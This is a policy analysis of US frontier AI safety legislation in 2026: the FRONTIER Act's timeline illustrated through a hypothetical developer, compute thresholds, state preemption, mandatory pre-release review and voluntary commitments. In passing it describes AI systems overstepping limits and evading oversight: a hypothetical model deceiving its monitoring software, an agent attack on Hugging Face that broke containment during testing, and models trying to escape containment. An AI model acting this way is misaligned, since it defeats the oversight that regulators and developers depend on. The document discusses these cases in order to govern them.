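In January, Calder renews its registration, pays its fee and reviews its safety framework. It decides to let its models become better at hacking before it adds safeguards. The federal minimum requirements allow this change, but Calder must publish a justification within 30 days.

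By April, Calder's engineers are using a new model to write code inside the company. The public doesn't know about the model yet, but the Under Secretary does, because Calder must send a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months. In May, without waiting for a reply, Calder releases the model and publishes a report on its intended uses, its restrictions, the risk assessments and their results.

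On 1 June, Calder's verification organization delivers its report, which it must do at least every six months. The Under Secretary receives the report at the same time as Calder, so the company cannot hide the findings from the government. The verifier finds that the model's weights are too easy to steal. Calder has until 15 June to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. By 1 July, Calder must send the Under Secretary its response and post a redacted copy of the original report on its website.

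On 10 August, Calder's staff discover that the model has been deceiving the software that monitors it, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. This counts as a critical safety incident, so Calder must report it within 72 hours. If the incident threatened somebody's life, Calder would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

The verification organization investigates and concludes on 20 August that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It has 72 hours from then to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The investigation itself has no deadline, and the Secretary does not have to act on the referral.

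If the Secretary issues a provisional order on 25 August, it takes effect as soon as Calder receives it. The Secretary would normally first give Calder notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. Calder has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. If Calder requests one on the last day, 4 September, the Secretary has until 4 October to decide. The provisional order expires on 9 October at the latest, so the Secretary may have only five days left to replace it with a final one. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. Until there is a final order, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

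The order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, later models trained substantially on the model's outputs. Calder therefore cannot avoid the order by releasing a copy under another name. The penalty for breaking the order is up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks it can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

In December, the verifier delivers its second report and the separate compliance auditor completes its annual one. Calder has 30 days to publish redacted versions of both.

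### Models below 10²⁶ operations

Calder's duties all apply only if its model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of his company's 2026 models took fewer, which is a serious problem for the bill.

Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but the duties depend on the model as well as the company. Anthropic could release a Claude model below the threshold without a public report, and would not have to apply its framework to that model. Losing control of the model would not count as a critical safety incident. However dangerous the model was, the Secretary could not suspend it by naming it in an order, though an order against a larger model could cover a smaller one trained on the larger model's outputs.

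The definition counts computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid the rules by moving work from pre-training to post-training. But it does not adjust for more efficient algorithms. Suppose a certain level of ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year and the computation needed falls by two-thirds in a year. Next year a developer could build an equally capable model with about 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations, and the rules would not apply to it.

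The bill requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking more efficient algorithms into account. But the Under Secretary can only raise the number, and Congress would have to pass another law to lower it. The state laws share the 10²⁶ figure, so they have a similar gap. If officials could raise or lower the number, they could adopt the 10²⁵ that Anthropic recommends and change it again when it became outdated.

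### Enforcement under older laws

Light-touch regulation also relies on officials who enforce laws that predate AI. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. It asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to what it calls "industry-leading age-specific protections", Tech Policy Press reported. California's suit of 16 November concerns a danger closer to those that frontier laws address. It alleges that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a foreseeable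 result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

These cases didn't require a legislature to foresee ChatGPT, but they start after the harm, and investigators have to get the facts from the company one demand at a time. Disclosure laws would make their work easier. A prosecutor can compare what the company did with its published framework, and an incident report shows when the company knew about a problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and the verifiers' assessments, and could sue for the bill's penalties themselves.

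### Whether an audit can change a company's behaviour

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and previously worked on responsible AI at Meta, thinks outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, who supports mandatory review, objects instead that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

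The FRONTIER Act partly addresses Bogen's point, because a verifier's finding can lead to a shutdown, but only when a catastrophe is imminent. In Calder's case, the weak protection of the model's weights was serious but not an emergency. The company had to respond to the report or pay a fine, but the bill sets no specific penalty for responding that it will do nothing. The Under Secretary's rules must cover circumstances that require corrective action, so they could fill this gap, but the bill leaves their content open. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to push companies into fixing known weaknesses early.

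Publicity would help somewhat, because insurers, customers and courts could learn that Calder had refused to protect its weights. But companies may redact public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or their own methods of preventing risk, and a description of weak security would be among the first things they removed. Customers would have to rely on the redacted version, although the Under Secretary can demand the full one.

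A second worry is that the developer chooses its own checkers, as it does under the White House accord, and that competition for its fees could reward the most lenient verifier. The bill forbids developers and their compliance auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids any payment that depends on the audit's result. Verifiers must disclose their funding and meet conflict-of-interest rules, and each report must describe any limits on what the developer let them see. The most useful protection may be the Under Secretary's power to order a new assessment to check an earlier one, since a lenient verifier would know that someone might repeat its work.

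The bill also weakens the pressure on verifiers by shielding licensed verification organizations from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is when someone died or was seriously injured and the plaintiff can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Supporters could argue, probably rightly, that no firm would take the job if one mistake exposed it to billions of dollars in claims. But the shield leaves the loss of a license as the main punishment for careless work, and the government may be reluctant to revoke a license if only two or three organizations can do the work. The bill at least requires annual reports to Congress on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are.

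Employees can reveal problems that an auditor never thinks to ask about. The bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it doesn't protect employees from being fired for doing so. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft included a title on whistleblowers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the bill, calls that title the draft's best-thought-out provision and recommends restoring it. Restoring it would take little effort and would help most with the problems auditors are likely to miss.

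### State laws and a single national rule

That earlier draft was the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. It ran to 269 pages and also covered research, cybersecurity and jobs. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft defined a large frontier developer by annual revenue of at least $500 million. The draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The sponsors later divided it into 11 bills, and its frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act.

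Supporters of overriding state laws, or preemption, argue that a model sold nationwide should not have to satisfy every state's legislature. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican who co-sponsors the bill, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause America to fall behind China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

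But most of those laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. At a debate on 1 December, the association's president, Matt Schruers, took his example of conflicting duties from online child safety, where some laws demand age checks while restricting the personal data needed to carry them out (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three frontier laws are much more alike. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as "essentially a national framework". The main difference is that Illinois requires an audit, and hiring an auditor breaks no rule in California or New York. The burden of a patchwork would grow if other states adopted incompatible definitions, and that possibility is a stronger argument for a national rule than the state of frontier law in 2026.

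State lawmakers answer that Congress would be removing the only frontier safety laws the country has. On 16 June, 203 of them, split almost evenly between the parties, wrote to Congress opposing the three-year freeze. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that they warned it would keep legislators from acting while AI advanced quickly. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the letter, said at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that his own frontier bill died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable".

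The FRONTIER Act preempts fewer subjects than the June draft did but has no expiry date. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, and their protections for children. A California law that requires summaries of training data, which the draft would have overridden, would therefore probably survive, and the consumer-protection suits against OpenAI should also be safe. The word "new" could cause litigation because it might seem to spare existing laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets.

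The timing is a more practical defect. The bill sets no later date for preemption, so the state laws would lose their force on enactment, a year before the federal duty to publish a framework begins. Verification would take longer still, since the Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one is licensed. Even if officials met every deadline, California's SB 53 could lose its force a year and a half before the last very large developer had to hire a verifier. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

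Trahan has moved further than that. On 19 November 2026 Trahan's office published a summary of a rewritten bill with what it calls "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. This would protect SB 315's audits and let states experiment, but it would give up much of the uniformity that attracted industry. Somebody would also have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, a state demands faster incident reports but no audit. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes broad preemption, suggested at the December debate that Congress could write a national law matching the strongest state protections. Courts would then settle direct conflicts in the usual way, and companies would have a common standard in practice.

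The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead alone. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, asked in August, after the Hugging Face attack, for new language on containing AI systems.

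Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. As of early December, there were no news reports of a hearing, and Trahan had not released the full text of the rewrite. The bill expires with the current Congress in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

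## The case for mandatory government review

Supporters of mandatory review want a government authority to examine the most powerful models before companies release them to the public. Some would also let that authority stop a company from training a model or using it internally. Supporters think disclosure laws act too late, because a report that reveals a danger may come out on the same day as the model.

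*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and Korinek, 2023) already treated frontier models as an emerging risk to public safety. The industry's best-known supporter of binding review is now Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who began supporting it in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains why he had earlier asked only for transparency. He takes seriously the point, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024 he saw a high risk that a safety law would burden developers and still miss the most important dangers. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how much damage a frontier model could do to computer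 security. His case therefore depends on some dangers now being definite enough to test for.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for review has four premises:

1. A frontier model could cause very large harm that nobody can undo.
2. Much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision to release the model.
3. The developer has reasons to underrate the danger.
4. Once the model is out, it may be impossible to recall.

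If all four are true, somebody other than the developer should examine the model before release and be able to stop it.

The strongest evidence that AI could cause large harm comes from cybersecurity. Mythos found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its legislative proposal. Amodei warned in September 2026 that misaligned AI agents could, within six to twelve months, build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Nothing close to that had happened by early November. None of the incidents that leading developers had disclosed involved widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic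 Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

People can also repair most of the damage from a cyberattack, though repairs cost money. An engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI would be much harder to reverse, but there is less evidence that current models could cause either than there is for cyberattacks. In June, Amodei himself wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow". The case for review as a guard against irreversible harm therefore still relies on forecasts.

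The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt those forecasts. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. If they are right, measures meant to contain a superintelligence would make things worse. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of shocks. This is a good argument against a ban, but a weaker one against a month of testing, since a criminal with an excellent hacking tool can do harm without superintelligence. Resilience can also depend on somebody holding a model back for a while, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

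An example with invented numbers shows how the premises about strangers and the developer's incentives combine. Suppose a 60-day review costs a developer $1 billion in lost profit and its customers another $1 billion. If the model is dangerous, it will do $500 billion of damage, but the developer can lose no more than the $50 billion it owns. The review has a 50 per cent chance of catching the danger. For society, the review is worth the cost if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.8 per cent, which is $2 billion divided by half of $500 billion. A developer that counts only its own losses would wait only if the chance were above 4 per cent. If the chance is between those two figures, the public would gain from a review that the company has no financial reason to accept.

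The result depends heavily on how good the tests are. If the review caught only one dangerous model in ten, the danger would have to exceed 4 per cent for society to gain from the review. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, about the skill of government examiners, which its supporters usually leave out.

Developers do not always underrate danger, at least in public. In 2025, Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But an executive can believe in the danger and still expect a rival to go ahead anyway. Review is also meant to catch the least careful company. If six developers each have a 95 per cent chance of handling a new generation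 of models responsibly, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one will not is 26 per cent.

Open-weight models cannot be recalled once they are released, so the case for a check before release is strongest for them. Other models are much easier to recall, as Anthropic showed when it had to suspend its most advanced ones for nearly three weeks in June 2026. But a company cannot take back answers a model has already given or weights somebody has stolen. For models on a company's own servers, a government could rely more on a fast, dependable way to shut them off.

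### Approval, waiting periods and court orders

Officials can stop a model in several ways, and the choice matters most when they are slow or unsure.

| Design | If the government does nothing | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The developer cannot release the model | The developer, to the agency or auditor |
| Waiting period with a power to object | The developer can release the model once the period ends | The agency, before the deadline |
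| Court order | The developer can release the model at any time | The government, to a judge |

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed an approval system for AI models in October 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the applicable standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026).

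In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a similar but weaker bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could release such a model, even as open source, without complying. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

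But the bill sets no pass mark. A developer that cooperated fully and got a damning report could release the model the next day. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests, so it is unclear whether a developer could release a model while the department was still testing it. The programme would mainly gather evidence for Congress. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from a research institute working on extinction risks from AI, welcomes the programme as a foundation for later governance. That description is fair, because the bill would give the government knowledge of dangerous models but no power to block them.

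The American AI Security Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026, would create a waiting period for government review. A developer would give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, MeriTalk reports.

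The 60-day deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but it could also let a dangerous model through because officials were too busy to finish reviewing it. If six developers each submitted a new or modified model every 30 days, and each review took the full 60 days, the agency would have 12 reviews under way at any time. Without enough staff to finish them all on time, it could seldom use its power to block a model.

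Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico made public in October 2026, would rely on the courts to suspend dangerous models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each company and its models. The company could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. It would also have to threaten more than $1 billion of damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other federal agency or official could suspend the model.

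The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* supports a clear numerical threshold and a hearing before a judge, because a president with vaguer powers could use them against companies he dislikes. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order and defend it afterwards.

Unlike pre-release review, the AI Kill Switch Act would apply after a system's release. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)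 reports that the bill would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

This suits an established commercial service, but it would not affect an open-weight model that people download for free. It might not cover a brand-new model either, given that description of the revenue test. A government that wanted to cover both would need a check before release as well as the switch.

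### Gates during training and internal use

A gate is a point that a developer cannot pass until somebody has checked the model. It comes before public release and can be an approval, a waiting period or a court order.

The best evidence for mandatory review is the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, yet the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and applies to systems offered to outsiders, while the breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. A review just before public release would also have come too late to prevent the breach.

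OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to outside customers. During research, models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the system that contains them. The company can therefore build checks into its work without stopping it, but nobody outside OpenAI has the power to block a model under this system.

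Amodei's plan of 30 November 2026 would supply one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five parts:

- Developers would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed private testers would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
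- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help develop the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- An agency such as CAISSI would set capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety could not go further.

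The wait of 60 to 90 days would delay only a model's use in building its successors, not its release to customers. Amodei wants this delay because he fears recursive self-improvement with less and less human involvement. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from speeding up.

A mandatory wait before each AI model can help build the next limits how many generations can follow one another in a year. Suppose the first new generation takes 180 days to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, any number of generations would fit into 360 days, because 180 + 90 + 45 and so on never exceeds 360. A 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, however fast the work becomes, and a 90-day wait would allow four. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already makes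 its own frontier models wait 14 days, which would allow 26. The rule has little effect while development is slow and matters most if it becomes very fast.

The plan is less definite about when officials could stop a model. It proposes no values for the capability thresholds, so an agency would have to decide what to measure and what level is too high.

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes requiring developers to get a licence before they train any model using more than 10²⁵ operations. Applicants would have to submit detailed plans for managing the model's risks and shutting it down. With no model to test yet, officials could judge only the company and its plans. They might catch a developer with poor security, but they could not determine whether the model would turn out to be dangerous.

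### What other regulated industries can teach

Advocates of review often say that AI should face the same rules as other dangerous products, but regulators of drugs, aircraft, reactors and banks do quite different things.

A drug regulator examines evidence from trials of a particular compound, at a particular dose, for a particular illness. The manufacturer has to show that the drug works and that its benefits justify its risks. A general-purpose model has no such fixed use, as Lyons objected. Reed writes in *View*, a Semafor column, that few people expect anyone can truly certify a model as safe, partly because people use it in every industry.

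Drug trials are a better guide to testing for one danger at a time. An examiner could test whether volunteers who use an AI model plan a hazardous laboratory procedure better than volunteers without it, much as a trial compares patients who take a drug with patients who do not. The slow pace of drug approval is less attractive. Amodei names drug regulation as one of his examples to follow in regulating AI, but complains in the same essay that drug regulators are too slow for what AI will bring.

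Amodei models his proposal mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer has to show through analysis, ground tests and flights that a new aircraft design meets published technical standards, and the FAA can ground aircraft already in service if it finds a fault. Amodei similarly wants governments to be able to block or reverse the release of an AI model.

Aviation has had a century to learn what those standards should be. Reed recalls that flying was dangerous in the 1920s and took decades of regulation and research to become safe. Investigators learned much of what they know from crashes. If an AI disaster could be irreversible, review is most urgent, but regulators can't safely use the usual method of learning from accidents what to test. Even with certification, the public still relies on the company. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking,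 and it certified Boeing's 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

An applicant for a reactor licence has to submit a detailed safety analysis showing that the plant can run without undue risk to the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes something similar for AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Such an explanation, called a safety case, puts the burden of proof on the company without fixing the tests in advance. OpenAI says it has begun to require safety cases internally.

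Nobody can yet calculate how often a model will decide to deceive its users and what will happen when it does, as engineers can for a pump failure in a nuclear reactor. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that AI risk management was still in its infancy and that research alone could easily take decades to bring it to maturity. He preferred rough safety practices that companies try out and revise quickly. If he is right, requiring the kind of proof expected of nuclear plants would either stop all frontier models or lead officials to accept arguments that only look rigorous.

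*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned paper from November 2026, borrows another part of nuclear regulation, the Department of Energy's system of sorting nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does something similar for laboratories that handle pathogens. The paper proposes that federal agencies publish a similar scale for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials could then ask for more protection as a model became more dangerous, instead of choosing only between release and a ban. But an AI examiner has to infer a model's abilities from its test results, and can't measure the hazard directly as a nuclear inspector can by weighing the material in a building.

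Government examiners monitor large banks all year. They study each bank's accounts, risk controls and management, and can order it to fix problems. They do not approve each loan. A bank can carry on with its business unless its supervisor finds something wrong, which puts much of the burden on the supervisor.

Following this approach, the unsigned paper would place teams of federal examiners inside the leading AI companies, with full access to facilities and models during development. It also notes that the Pentagon stations staff inside weapons plants. Amodei's embedded evaluators would play a similar role, but would come from outside organisations and would not necessarily be federal officials.

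Of the four, bank supervision fits AI best in one respect, because it does not depend on a single examination before release and can reach models that the public never sees. But the paper does not specify what happens if an examiner finds that a commercial model's safeguards are too weak. This omission seems to matter, because the Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 found that supervisors had identified serious problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. AI examiners also have no figure comparable to the minimum capital that banks are required to hold.

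Outside evaluators may also get too little access. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies that promised evaluators employee-level access have not fully delivered it, partly to protect their intellectual property. A federal examiner with a legal right to enter would be in a stronger position than an evaluator who needs the company's permission.

### The charge of regulatory capture

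Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, made the argument at more length, according to Freedom Bunker. He said that if the rules apply only to companies that can afford large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and keep others out. He also complained that Amodei says a lot about making AI trustworthy but doesn't address how to make the officials who would control it trustworthy.

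Anthropic's answer is to exempt small firms. Its June proposal would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. But a company that hoped to overtake Anthropic would have to pass those thresholds first, so the exemption helps firms that build products on frontier models more than those that want to train them.

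In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha replies that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept making them as Anthropic caught up. That is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, but a company that already delays its models for safety would still benefit if its rivals had to do the same, whatever its reason for asking for the rule.

Looking at what a law would do is more useful than looking at who proposed it. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest two relevant tests in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. A policy should not put more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that people are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. A mandatory wait for everyone does well on the first test because no careful company loses ground by waiting. How it does on the second depends on who runs the agency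 and how firms can appeal.

Critics can find better evidence of regulatory capture in Anthropic's October draft than in the November plan. The draft would let companies pay their own evaluators, allow only one agency to seek a model's suspension, and override some state laws. Large developers could benefit considerably from such a lenient law, even if it harmed no start-ups.

### The charge that Anthropic's bill is too weak

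According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading laboratories had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz criticized the draft more harshly in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The piece quotes and answers a long reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government.

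Cimino and Mowshowitz disagree most sharply about the courts. Cimino compares the power to halt a model to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemical hazards, and says a judge should act quickly but apply a meaningful standard to prevent abuse. He accepts that the standard cannot be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz thinks officials must be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He adds that the evaluator the company chooses may be the government's only source of information about what is happening inside.

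Mowshowitz has the stronger argument if the case for review rests on irreversible harm, because by the time the government can prove to a judge that a catastrophe is imminent, it may be too late to prevent one. But Cimino's worry about abuse is also reasonable. A law could let officials impose a short hold on their own authority, then require them to persuade a judge to extend it. Companies would lose some time to mistaken holds, but no official could keep a model off the market for long without evidence.

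Critics also object to the thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz regards the attack on Hugging Face, which reached neither, as proof that they are too high. Cimino replies that Anthropic took them from California law and that they don't protect companies from liability for smaller harms. He also says the draft would require a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. That requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would not by itself let the government suspend the model responsible.

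Cimino conceded more on other points. He said Anthropic would revise the clause overriding state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said the company was still looking for ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. On internal use, he could point to a provision already in the draft that would let a court halt a dangerous model inside the company. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a big improvement on earlier proposals.

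Six weeks later, Amodei's November plan went further than the draft. He wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could add to, opposed any weakening of liability, and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the plan's tests and audits would be effective. He pointed out that Anthropic already keeps one safety document for California's law and another for its own use, and feared that companies could satisfy a legal duty to report on risks without revealing much.

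Some politicians consider any system of review inadequate. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and Casar wrote in response to the November plan, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop the technology first and because he believes that companies can build AI safely. Review makes sense as a middle course only if he is right that AI can be built safely. If no test could show that a superintelligent model was safe, an honest examiner would have to refuse every one, with much the same effect as Casar's ban.

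## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

AI companies have kept many of their voluntary commitments. They have a worse record on promises that could make them lose their lead over rivals, and several of the largest companies have weakened or withdrawn such promises. Most of the evidence comes from what companies publish about themselves, so kept promises are easier to confirm than broken ones.

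### Scoring companies against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They used only information the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each question. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

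The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41.

Some of those points were easy to earn. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise the models. Companies whose models produce no pictures or sound got full marks on watermarking, which accounts for four of the 30 questions, and this added about 13 percentage points to their scores.

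The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it reports average 17. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, but the company may still have kept it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish such proof, and publishing details of their security could help thieves. The low score on protecting model weights may therefore reflect secrecy as much as poor security. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed a company's behavior. OpenAI hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do such testing.

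The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company had to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from around that time, shows 11 companies with published frameworks, although xAI's was only a draft. Some other signatories, such as the Chinese developer 01.AI, had published nothing.

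More than a year later, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no published framework at Mistral or the Chinese developer Z.ai, both of which had signed in Seoul. Whether a company has published a framework is not open to dispute, but it is much harder to tell whether the company follows it.

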